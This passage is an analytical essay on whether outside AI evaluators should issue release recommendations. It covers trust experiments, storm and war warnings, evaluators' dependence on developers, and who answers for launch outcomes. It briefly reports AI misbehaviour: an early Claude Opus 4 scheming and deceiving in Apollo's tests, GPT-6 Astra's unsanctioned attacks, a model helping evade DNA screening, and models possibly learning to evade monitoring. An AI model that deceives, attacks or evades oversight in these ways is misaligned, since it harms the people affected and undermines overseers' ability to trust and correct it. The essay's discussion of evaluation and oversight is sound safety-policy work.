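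The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19. Among Trump supporters who had not heard about the endorsement, 37% asked for the article from *Nature*, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had. Hearing about the endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. It changed hardly anyone's view of the candidates.

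Zhang tested people once, so the effect may have faded, and telling people about an endorsement in a survey differs from their seeing it in the news. People who read about the endorsement also read *Nature*'s criticism of how Trump had handled the pandemic, while the comparison group read neither. The criticism alone might therefore have caused much of the damage, a possibility that matters a good deal for evaluators and that Zhang lists as a question for later research. Beall and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the same information about the danger and adding the advice for some.

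Before showing the message, Zhang also asked people how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Among Trump supporters, trust fell two to three times as much for those who had thought it not at all likely as for those who were sure it had happened. This fits the earlier example of the campaigner, since people who already knew *Nature*'s position had less to learn from the endorsement.

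### How close a release recommendation is to partisanship

Zhang explains the difference from Kotcher's results with a scale from the climate scientist Simon Donner. At one end scientists report results, further along they support a policy, and near the far end they urge a political tactic, such as voting for a particular candidate. Advice to delay a model belongs around the middle. It concerns one product and, ideally, a danger the evaluator has studied, so it is closer to Dr Wilson's call to limit emissions than to *Nature*'s editorial.

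Advice to delay a model could still come to look like the nuclear post if readers believe the evaluator wants all AI development to slow down, because they may see the advice as an excuse to promote that goal. If the evaluator advises waiting until a specified safeguard works, readers can compare that reason with the findings. But an evaluator who adds that the model shows why the whole industry should pause has moved towards the far end of Donner's scale, and has probably gone beyond the expertise its tests give it.

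Careful wording can reduce the trust an adviser loses by making a recommendation. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* (2024), Post and Bienzeisler compared two ways for a scientist to advise on policy. The "epistocrat" treats the science as proof that a policy is right, whereas the "honest broker" presents a policy option, separates the scientific claims from the political ones and admits that a single discipline sees only part of the problem. The honest broker style narrowed political divides in trust in the scientist and the findings, mainly by raising trust among the people whose politics the advice challenged most. This is a reason for an AI evaluator to state how much risk it found separately from how it weighed that risk against the benefits of a release.

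Many people seem to accept scientists who advise on policy. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found that 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. About a quarter of the sample took neither side on questions about scientists' role in policy, so supporters of advocacy probably outnumbered opponents by about two to one. More people, 83%, favoured scientists telling the public about science.

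Opinions about scientists in general do not show how unwelcome advice affects trust in a particular scientist. Cologna and colleagues also found that conservatives and people on the right were less supportive of scientists' involvement, and these are often the people whose trust is in question. People who trusted scientists more wanted them more involved, but the survey cannot show which attitude came first.

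### Developers and ministers as readers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary people who read one short text by a stranger. A developer's safety staff can study a test's transcripts and often rerun the test, and they may have worked with the evaluator for years. They should therefore be less likely than the public to dismiss a finding because of the advice that came with it.

On the other hand, the executives who decide on a launch usually want it to happen, so they may be more like the Trump supporters in Zhang's experiment, who learned that a journal opposed the candidate they favoured. None of these experiments gave developers' staff identical findings with and without a recommendation, which would be the obvious test.

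Ministers rely on officials to check technical claims, and they answer to voters, so the public's reaction to an evaluator can affect them even if they trust its work. *Exploring perceptions of credible science among policy stakeholders* (2016), a study of people involved in nuclear policy, found that groups differed over what counts as expertise, what makes a scientist trustworthy and which of the two matters more. The experiments on the public are therefore a poor guide to how any one official or executive will react. They are more relevant to a published report, particularly one from a safety institute, because the institute needs to keep its standing when the government changes.

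People also care about an expert's politics and employer. In an experiment reported in *Public perception of scientists*, Americans choosing a scientist to advise their local area generally preferred one who was politically neutral, although both Republicans and Democrats also liked scientists from their own party. They favoured scientists at universities over those in industry or government. An evaluator that never makes recommendations may still lose trust because of its connection to the company whose model it tests.

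### METR's policy and Leicht's proposal

METR tries to explain rather than persuade, and has described how hard this can be even when it is only reporting a finding. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when allowed to use AI tools, although they had expected to work faster. Many people at METR believed that AI was advancing quickly, and METR had recently published research suggesting that it was. In its notes on communicating the trial, METR wrote that it had considered leading with the programmers' mistaken expectations, a result that had stronger evidence and seemed more likely to hold in other settings. It decided to put the slowdown in the title of its main chart, because it had measured a real effect and might have been playing it down to suit its own views.

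The notes reject publishing only data or only conclusions. Publishing only data would make METR less likely to impose its opinions, but hurried readers would misunderstand the results, and people who knew less would write the summaries. If METR published only the conclusions it believed, its mistakes would mislead everyone. METR sees a place for "advocacy-shaped" communication, but generally puts accuracy and rigour first, even when that means giving up possible influence.

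This policy doesn't rule out release recommendations. METR's reason for writing its own summaries might even support them, since if the evaluator doesn't explain what its results mean for a launch, the developer's publicity staff may do it instead. But while METR knows best what its trial showed, it usually knows less than the developer about what a launch would achieve.

METR also warns publicly, on its website, that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and it describes its mission as publishing evidence so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes. It designed an approach in which developers tie their safeguards to a model's measured abilities, and many developers have adopted policies based on it. Readers who think fears of losing control of AI are exaggerated already have a reason to doubt an alarming METR report. If Zhang's results apply here, a recommendation to delay a model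 would reduce trust in METR less than it would reduce trust in a laboratory whose opinions nobody knew. Publishing the slowdown result should have made sceptics trust METR more, because the result made AI look less capable than many METR staff believed.

Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the political risk comes more from campaigns to make testing compulsory than from advice about models. Some donors fund both evaluators and policy groups that want governments to use evaluations in regulation. Opponents can then accuse the policy groups of creating work for evaluators with the same donors. Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, who was involved in drafting SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks later removed the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks it had already reduced political support.

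Leicht would separate evaluation from advocacy. Evaluators would become ordinary companies with less attachment to a cause, and bodies with no stake in the industry, such as safety institutes and civil society groups, would hire them and choose what they test. The plan needs these independent customers to have enough money to keep the evaluators in business. A commercial evaluator that came to rely on developers' fees would have a stronger reason to please developers than METR, which has never accepted funding from AI companies.

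Leicht, however, would like evaluations to end in a clear recommendation, somewhere between "don't release this at all" and "release this with no limitations". He argues that evaluators lose credibility when they publish alarming results, the developer releases the model anyway and nothing bad happens. Critics can then say that the evaluators raised a false alarm, even if they never advised against a release. Evaluators also have an incentive to produce more dramatic results, because the press likes them and developers can use them as evidence that their models are powerful. A clear recommendation would let outsiders check later who really raised an alarm. It could come from the evaluator or from another body that combines the results.

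This is a good reply to the view that saying less is always safer for an evaluator's reputation. But a recommendation would not settle as much as Leicht hopes. If an evaluator advises against a release because it correctly estimates a 2% chance of disaster, and the developer goes ahead, the evaluator will look wrong 49 times out of 50. If the developer follows the advice, nobody finds out what the model would have done. Outsiders would need many recommendations, each with a risk estimate, to tell a careful evaluator from an alarmist.

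### What METR has disclosed about its dependence

There is little direct evidence on whether evaluators lose access when they make recommendations. After Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published the advice and used Apollo again a few months later to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strong criticism does not always end a relationship either. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 was followed by another review in November. These cases are only partly reassuring, because an evaluator that lost access over its advice might not say so, and one that feared losing access might never have given the advice.

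There is better evidence that evaluators adjust their work to keep access. In its Frontier Risk Report on the AI agents inside four large developers, METR wrote that it relies on good working relationships with these companies and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions.

Each company could leave the project without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details about themselves, and METR set itself a fairly high bar for objecting to these changes. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to those conclusions.

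Leaving out a weak claim is usually good practice, and an evaluator with no need for access might have made the same choice. The lack of comparisons is a larger loss, because a customer or legislator might want to know which company was doing worst. Companies' right to withdraw quietly could do even more harm. If five companies joined a project like this and the one with the worst results withdrew, readers would see four fairly good results and never learn of the fifth. The published report would then give too favourable a picture overall, even if every finding in it were correct.

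The companies had no right to approve the Frontier Risk Report itself, although METR sent them a draft a week before publication. OpenAI had more control over METR's later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post about the evaluation. METR explains in a footnote that both sides informally understood the review to cover confidential information and intellectual property, not conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

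A right to block publication would probably affect a release recommendation more than a test score. An evaluator can often publish a score once the model is public, because anyone with access can run a similar test. A release recommendation tends to draw on incident reports, plans and monitoring results that only the developer has. Even if OpenAI never used its right, an evaluator drafting a recommendation would know that the company could block it.

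### The British institute's access in September and October 2026

An evaluator can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its advice. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited set of American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic had never before released a model without giving it to the institute first. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad.

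On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) connects the request to three models the companies had launched on September 22: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

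A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, unless the American agencies had already finished with that model. The stated reasons concerned security and nationality, and none of these accounts connects the request, or Anthropic's earlier decision, to anything the institute had recommended.

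The White House then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of October 11 that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports, though the request itself may have been in force for longer. They also conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted, and note that it faces growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits.

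An evaluator that gives up recommendations to protect its access may therefore be giving them up for something the developer cannot guarantee. The institute published its report on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks during the interruption, on September 28, four days after the Politico report. It did so even though its future access was uncertain and one of its main partners would presumably have preferred not to read the findings.

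### Whether dependence distorts findings as much as advice does

Dependence on a company and recommendations can both bias a report, but readers are more likely to notice a recommendation. A sceptical reader who sees advice against a release can check the findings for exaggeration, but can't see that an evaluator has dropped a comparison to keep a company's goodwill. Readers know about METR's omissions only because METR disclosed them, and a less scrupulous evaluator could have made worse ones without disclosing them.

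It is harder to say which of the two problems is larger. In the experiments, advice within a scientist's field mostly had little effect on credibility, and the worst loss was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Nobody has measured how much dependence changes evaluators' reports, and METR's account suggests that it affected details more than conclusions. But METR is unusually well funded by donors and can risk annoying a company. For a small evaluator with only one or two developers as partners, dependence is probably the more serious problem.

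An evaluator's need for access can also influence whether it makes a recommendation. If it gives advice on some releases but not others, readers cannot tell whether it stayed silent because it had no objection or because it was reluctant to upset the developer. A published policy of always recommending, or of never doing so, would remove this ambiguity. Readers would also know what to expect, which should reduce the damage if, as in Zhang's experiment, trust falls most among people who are surprised.

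## Whether findings without advice are acted on

An evaluator that never gives advice may keep its readers' trust but have no effect on what they do. A developer's executives may not see what a test result means for a launch, and customers who hear that an outside body tested a model may assume that the model passed. Sherman Kent thought late in life that a warning was incomplete until its recipient acted on it. Researchers who study storms, wars and everyday decisions have since looked at whether advice makes people more likely to act, and their results favour advice less than one might expect.

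### Thunderstorm warnings in Switzerland

A standard weather warning gives only a storm's strength, place and time. Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2018) tested whether people respond better when the warning also recommends precautions or describes the likely damage. They analysed answers from 1,121 people in German-speaking Switzerland who imagined receiving a thunderstorm warning on their phones while walking in the foothills of the Jura.

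Everyone learned to expect gusts above 120 km/h, large hail and heavy rain. One group learned nothing more. Another also got a list of recommendations, such as to shelter in a building or a car and to keep off mountain ridges. A third got a list of possible damage, including flash floods, falling trees and landslides, and the last group got both lists. People then rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. The averages for two of the statements were:

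| Content of the warning | Would stop the hike at once | Knew how to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Storm only | 3.86 | 3.83 |
| Storm and recommendations | 3.95 | 4.17 |
| Storm and likely damage | 4.01 | 3.95 |
| Storm, damage and recommendations | 4.22 | 4.26 |

The two lists together clearly worked, raising the intention to stop by 0.36 points, a little over a third of a standard deviation. Recommendations alone raised it by only 0.09, a difference that chance would often produce between groups of about 280 people. In their published summary, Weyrich and colleagues credit recommendations given alone with a significant effect on intended behaviour. The fuller figures in Weyrich (2020), *To act or not to act*, a doctoral thesis, support a narrower claim, which is that recommendations helped people who had also read about the damage. Their intention to stop rose by a further 0.21 points. (The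 gap between 0.09 and 0.21 could itself be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that advice works only alongside a description of harm.)

People who got only the recommendations knew much better what to do but were hardly more inclined to do it. Across the whole sample, the people who felt most concerned for their safety were the most likely to stop. Knowing how to respond made no detectable difference once Weyrich had accounted for the other ratings.

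In an AI evaluation, the list of possible damage corresponds to a risk judgment. An evaluator that publishes a refusal rate and advises against release, without explaining what harm could follow, has issued the equivalent of a "storm and recommendations" warning. If executives respond somewhat like the Swiss hikers, describing the harm would probably influence them more than adding the advice did.

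In the experiment, the people who got both lists also found the warning the clearest and most credible of the four. This counters an objection to advice from some of the forecasters and emergency officials whom Weyrich interviewed, who feared that longer warnings would overwhelm people or that very general advice would make a warning look ridiculous.

These results all measure what people said they would do in an imaginary storm. Weyrich later ran a field experiment with real wind warnings sent through Wetter-Alarm, a Swiss weather app. This time, describing the likely damage had no effect on what people did, but stronger winds and shorter notice did make them act. The proposed explanation is that people in real danger decide quickly and by feeling. The experiment doesn't show whether advice helps, because the standard warnings already included a safety tip, as the *Point-by-point response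 to the reviews* of the published paper makes clear. The results may also be less relevant to an executive who has weeks to decide about a launch.

In another experiment in the thesis, Weyrich gave 1,195 people two warnings about the same rainstorm and asked whether they would cancel a party and barbecue. When the warnings matched, the average intention to cancel was 3.88 out of 5. It fell to 3.70 when the forecasts were identical but the maps used different colour scales, and to 3.56 when the warnings also differed on the storm's severity. People who received the most inconsistent pair were also keener to look for more information. Evaluators who agree about an AI model but rate it on different scales might cause the same hesitation, and contradictory release recommendations could well cause more.

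### Whether decision-makers want a recommended choice

Psychologists have usually defined advice as a recommendation to choose a particular option. Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, compared this with a recommendation against an option, information about the options, guidance on how to decide, and sympathy. Jarrett (2010), in *How to give advice*, describes the first of their two studies, in which hundreds of students rated how satisfied they would be with various combinations of help from a friend on fictional decisions, such as which job to apply for. The students liked every type of help but consistently preferred information about the options.

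In the second study, a new group of students decided where to open a shop, how to lay off staff or how to invest an inheritance, and imagined they had asked an expert for help. Information again ranked first, but this time a recommended choice also did particularly well, especially for the investment.

Dalal and Bonaccio's results are decent evidence that people who must decide want information, and that they welcome a recommendation more when they have asked an expert for one. The results are weaker evidence about what evaluators should do, because the study measured how much people liked the advice. A developer that hopes to launch may like information without a recommendation because it leaves the company free to launch. The students were also choosing for themselves, so they had no reason to avoid unwelcome facts. A developer may have one, since much of the harm from a bad release would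 fall on people outside the company.

AI developers also seem more likely to act on advice they asked for. OpenAI asked METR for suggestions on how to test gpt-oss and reported adopting about half of them. Anthropic asked Apollo Research to test Claude Opus 4 for sabotage, which is not quite the same as asking whether to deploy it. Developers will probably take a release recommendation more seriously if they agreed beforehand that the evaluator would give one than if it comes unprompted.

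### Warnings about wars and a pandemic

The political scientist Christoph Meyer has spent years studying why governments ignore warnings of war. *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) compares how three governments and three international organisations dealt with warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. One chapter, *Outside-In Warnings*, draws on interviews with 154 people at campaign groups and think tanks, and with 127 journalists and officials.

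Meyer and his co-authors argue in their final chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, that many such failures followed unclear warnings, though people usually blame leaders for lacking the will to act on clear ones. In most analytical reports about the countries concerned, the warning was not labelled as one, was heavily hedged, or was buried in routine reporting. A reader could easily have missed that the analyst was alarmed.

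An earlier chapter, *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, divides the claims a warning can contain into knowledge (roughly, what is likely to happen), relevance (why it matters to the recipient) and action (what the recipient could do). An AI evaluator that reports only findings supplies part of the knowledge claims. A risk judgment supplies the rest of them and much of the relevance claims.

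It is harder to establish whether the action claims helped. Meyer and colleagues name six main factors behind persuasive warnings: how hard the case was to diagnose, how much was politically at stake, the ability and credibility of the officials who gave the warning, the involvement of a few credible outsiders, competition from other issues, and policymakers' existing biases. They do not include whether the warning proposed an action. A recommendation probably can't make up for an evaluator's poor reputation, or for reporting in a week when the company is dealing with a lawsuit.

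In an essay on the coronavirus pandemic, *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) nevertheless writes that the best warnings contain recommendations that leaders can act on at once, ideally with a range of options. His example is the model that a team at Imperial College London published in March 2020, which gave the British government projected deaths under each policy it was discussing. That comparison resembles the opportunity analysis that the CIA came to favour. But the Imperial team also concluded that suppressing the epidemic was the only viable strategy, so the case cannot show whether ministers responded to the comparison or to that conclusion.

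Meyer also writes that advisers lose credibility if they propose something leaders regard as politically impossible, but may leave out the best option if they propose only what looks possible. According to a Reuters account he cites, British experts early in the pandemic considered a lockdown like those in China and Italy inconceivable and did not examine it in depth. The government imposed one in late March. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by assuming that no developer would give up a finished model. OpenAI did give one up, GPT-6.1 Astra.

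Some of the British scientists had been content to be heard and understood. One of them, Jonathan Ball, later wondered whether they should have gone on television and told people to be "petrified". In hindsight a stronger warning seems justified, but Meyer points out that many officials still remembered the swine flu of 2009, when critics accused Britain of overreacting to a disease that turned out much milder than expected. A scientist who had sounded equally alarmed in 2009 would have had less credibility in 2020.

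Meyer's advice is also conditional. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) concludes that organisations that cannot give credible prescriptions should focus on high-quality reporting, because bad prescriptions damage their credibility. This applies to a small evaluator that has tested one ability of a model for two weeks and knows little about the rest of the launch.

### When developers act on findings alone

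In a few cases, an AI developer appears to have acted on an outside finding that came with no release recommendation. SecureBio found that an early GPT-6.2 Astra would sometimes help evade DNA screening, and OpenAI appears to have fixed the fault, although it might have done so anyway. In spring 2026, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about the risk from automated research. METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report. In both cases the evaluator gave a specific criticism to the people who could deal with it, and the remedy was fairly obvious.

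METR's most famous finding had neither advantage. In March 2025 it published a chart showing that the time horizon of AI agents, the measure it later applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, had been doubling about every seven months. The chart did not imply that anyone in particular should act, and readers drew their own conclusions. Kevin Roose wrote in the New York Times that optimists took it as a sign that human-level AI was close, and people worried about safety as evidence of approaching doom. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of Sequoia, a large venture capital firm, called the performance of such agents the "one exponential curve to bet on".

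Some people in AI safety now argue that measuring general abilities can do more harm than good for this reason. They say a neutral measurement is most useful to whoever is readiest to use it, and that investors and AI companies are readier than the public. If so, the chart may have drawn more money into the development that METR worries about. They compare the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that the law had become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because every chip company invested enough to keep up with the predicted pace.

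One reply is that AI progress depends on computing power, data and model size, and would have followed much the same curve if nobody had charted it. This is only partly convincing, because companies buy computing power with investors' money, and the chart might affect what investors do. Still, it cannot have influenced models already released by March 2025, and nobody has shown that it changed anyone's investment afterwards. Sequoia's partners had plenty of other evidence that agents were improving. Governments also read the chart, and they have more reason than investors to act on the risks.

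Even if the criticism is right, it is a weak argument for release recommendations, because Sequoia could have quoted the curve and ignored any advice printed under it. The critics themselves propose measuring different things. For example, they approve of tests of how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning, because a bad result implies that the developer should make the model easier to monitor. A bad result on SecureBio's screening test also implies what to fix. An evaluator can therefore do a lot to make its findings usable when it designs the test, before it decides whether to give advice.

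### How a test becomes an implied approval

When developers announce a model, they often say who tested it. If the announcement doesn't include the tester's opinion of the release, some readers will infer one.

How much readers should infer from an evaluator's silence depends on whether the evaluator would have objected to a dangerous model. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If the evaluator objects to 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, its silence should lower the reader's estimate to about 2%. If the evaluator never comments on releases, its silence should leave the estimate at 10%. A reader who mistakes the second kind of evaluator for the first will underestimate the risk by a factor of about four.

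METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude before their release in 2023. In May 2024, Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that many people in AI safety believed METR had standing access to new models, but that it seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. If specialists could overestimate the checking this much, ordinary customers presumably could too.

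The same year, METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which denied that it had "audited" either model. METR described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations and gave several reasons not to treat it as oversight. It had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. The companies had made no formal commitment to use the results in deciding on release, and METR had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR might therefore have had to stay quiet even about an alarming result, so its silence provided almost no reassurance.

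Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had tried to prevent the same misunderstanding a few months earlier. It did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe", according to *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (Buckley, 2024). The institute described itself as a supplementary layer of oversight.

Anthropic continued the practice of citing outside tests in its 2026 account of Claude Mythos Preview, which included results from METR and from Epoch AI, a research organisation. *METR*, an online summary of that account, reports that METR tested a pre-release snapshot on an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, but it judged ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. These findings are useful for understanding how well the model does research,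 but a customer who learned only that METR had tested it could easily suppose that METR had looked for every serious danger.

The same is true of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) focused more on what the model could do than on whether it was inclined to misbehave, because it considered ability the more important limit on catastrophic risk for the time being. It added that an ordinary test before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, since that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR stated these limits in its own post, along with a warning that the evaluation was not formal oversight, but a developer's announcement need not repeat them.

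Nobody seems to have measured how often readers of such announcements infer approval, but METR's clarification and the institute's disclaimer show that evaluators consider the risk real. A release recommendation would remove the ambiguity. So would a disclaimer like METR's for gpt-oss, if the developer printed it next to the results.

### Whether a verdict displaces the reasons

Advice can also fail if readers remember "do not release" and never look at the evidence. A psychology experiment tested something close to this, and to implied approval. In "Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?" (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some also had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. The computer was usually but not always right, while the instruments were completely reliable.

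Participants with the computer often missed events that it did not flag, and missed them more often than participants who had to watch the instruments without one. They had assumed that no alert meant no problem. They also sometimes followed recommendations that the instruments contradicted. The participants were busy and got their advice from a machine, so the size of the effect may not carry over to executives who have weeks to read a report. But the experiment does show that people who rely on a source can be misled by what it leaves out as well as by what it recommends.

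Other experiments, by contrast, have found that people give advice too little weight. In "Advice Taking in Decision Making" (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to estimate historical dates, showed them somebody else's estimates and let them revise their own. People favored their first estimates, and their revised ones were less accurate than if they had weighted the two more equally. A developer's executives, who know the model well and want to sell it, seem more likely to underrate an evaluator's advice than to follow it blindly. Legislators and customers have no first opinion to defend, so they are more likely to rely on a verdict instead of the evidence.

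TechCrunch's headline about Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4 was that a safety institute had advised against releasing an early version of the model. The article also explained that Apollo had tested a version with a bug that Anthropic said it had fixed, and that many of the tests used extreme scenarios. People who read only the headline got the advice without the reasons, but they probably wouldn't have heard of the findings at all if Apollo had left the advice out.

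Even when a report makes no recommendation, readers can take a number from it and skip the reasoning, just as they can with a recommendation. METR's chart circulated for more than a year among people who never read how METR had chosen its tasks. When METR published three incompatible estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and endorsed none of them, eWEEK still thought it necessary to explain that the highest estimate did not show that the model could reliably do 270 hours of human work.

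## Who answers for the outcome

Some people object to evaluators giving advice because evaluators won't have to answer for what happens next. They would still object even if giving advice didn't reduce trust in evaluators and readers gave it exactly the weight it deserved. Nixon made this point when he reminded his intelligence officers that only he had to run for office. In AI, the objection concerns people who had no say in a launch and could suffer from it. They ought to be able to hold somebody to account for the outcome, and they have no way to do that with an evaluator.

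### The argument and its premises

The objection is easiest to examine as an argument with three premises:

1. A decision to release a model imposes risks on people who took no part in it.
2. Whoever makes such a decision should be answerable to the people who bear the risks.
3. Evaluators are not answerable to those people.

Evaluators should therefore not make release decisions. A decision-maker is "answerable" here if other people can demand reasons for the decision and, if those reasons are bad, impose a penalty such as dismissal, a fine or damages.

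Releasing a model imposes risks on outsiders. For example, the victims of an attack on a hospital's computers may never have used the model that helped the attackers. But withholding a model also affects outsiders, such as patients who would have benefited from research it could have sped up. These patients will probably never find out, so an evaluator that wrongly stopped a model would hear fewer complaints than a developer that wrongly released one. If anything, this makes it more worrying for an evaluator to have the power to decide.

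The claim that evaluators are not answerable is truer of some than of others. METR's board and donors can penalise it for bad work, but the public cannot. The directors of the British AI Security Institute work for ministers, who answer to Parliament, and MPs can also question the institute directly. It gave evidence on October 13, 2026, the opening day of an inquiry described in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Lack of accountability is therefore a stronger argument against giving METR a veto than against giving the institute one.

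The conclusion doesn't cover advice in either case. The argument rules out recommendations only if recommending a decision amounts to making it. It usually doesn't, since a developer can read the advice, disagree and launch anyway. But it can if the consequences of disagreeing are too severe.

### When advice becomes a decision

A company's executives might weigh every risk they care about and still expect to gain $100 million from a release that an evaluator has publicly advised against. If ignoring the advice would cost the company $10 million in bad publicity, the executives still have a real choice. If it would cost $1 billion, because insurers would refuse cover or large customers would leave, the evaluator has in effect made the decision, whatever its report calls the advice.

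Developers currently seem to face few consequences if they release a model without an evaluator's approval. Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released a later version without a retest by Apollo and faced no legal penalty for doing so. The British institute also cannot impose decisions on companies or governments, according to an article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy.

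The same article, by a Google policy fellow, reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before the launch. Once OpenAI knew about them, it may have had little choice but to have them fixed first. The facts constrained the company, and any competent tester who found them would have had to report them, so it would be odd to say the institute had taken over OpenAI's decision. An evaluator takes over a decision when its own weighing of risks and benefits binds the company, because another evaluator with the same facts could have weighed them differently.

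Credit ratings show how evaluators can gradually gain power over decisions while still claiming only to give opinions. Agencies such as Moody's publish opinions about whether borrowers will repay their debts. From the 1970s, American regulators increasingly wrote these opinions into their rules, so that some funds could hold only highly rated bonds and a poor rating could shut a borrower out of part of the market. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that the agencies were really selling "regulatory licenses". They had some of a regulator's power, but in court they defended their ratings as opinions entitled to much the same protection as a newspaper editorial. After the financial crisis of 2008, in which many highly rated mortgage securities collapsed, Congress told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules.

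A law that banned any model an evaluator had advised against would repeat the mistake. An insurance contract with the same condition might also repeat it, if no company could operate without the insurance.

Elected decision-makers can also find advice hard to refuse. A minister who overrides a published "do not release" and then faces a disaster will probably have to resign, while one who follows bad advice to delay a model may face no consequences. This makes a published "no" harder to override than a published "yes", so an institute that advises ministers in public should expect them to follow its objections more often than the evidence alone would justify. It could reduce this pressure by giving its estimate of the risk and explaining what would make a release reasonable, because a minister who disagreed could then say exactly which part they disputed.

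### When the decision-maker is a private company

The argument depends on someone better placed than the evaluator making the decision. In Britain and the United States, the developer currently decides, and the premise that disqualifies evaluators applies to developers too, because the people who bear the risks of a launch cannot vote out the developer's chief executive.

Courts can make a company pay damages, which gives it a reason to be careful, but it cannot lose more than it owns. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, analysed the consequences in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). For instance, a company worth $200 billion might expect to earn $5 billion from a model that could do $1 trillion of damage to other people. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would release the model only when the probability of disaster was below 0.5%. Since it can pay at most $200 billion,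 it would accept any probability below 2.5%. At 1%, the company would expect to gain $3 billion, while everyone else would expect $10 billion of damage and at most $2 billion in compensation.

This assumes that courts always hold the developer liable. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. Those businesses are often less powerful and worse placed to spot the danger. If the developer in the example above could pass on all but $100 billion of its liability, it would tolerate a 5% chance of disaster.

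Companies also answer questions from legislators. At the October hearing, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Poor answers can embarrass a company, but MPs cannot dismiss its executives or stop its next launch.

If the premises are right, developers should not make the most dangerous of these decisions alone. The natural conclusion is that a public authority should decide, since giving evaluators a veto would only replace one unelected decision-maker with another. Until a public authority does decide, an evaluator that makes no recommendation about a release needs a reason other than democratic deference, such as not knowing enough about the release.

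### Whether a published recommendation puts a refusal on record

An evaluator might also make a developer more accountable by advising it in public. After an accident, a company can claim that nobody foresaw the danger, or that it weighed the evidence reasonably. A published recommendation against release makes both claims harder to defend. A court, a journalist or a committee of MPs can ask why the company went ahead, and compare its answer with what it said at the time.

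However, much of this effect comes from findings. If Apollo had reported only how often the early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived, Anthropic would still have known about the danger, and so would anyone who read its system card. The recommendation added evidence that a specialist who had seen the model's behaviour thought it serious enough to keep the model out of use. That made Anthropic's later decision not to order a retest look more significant.

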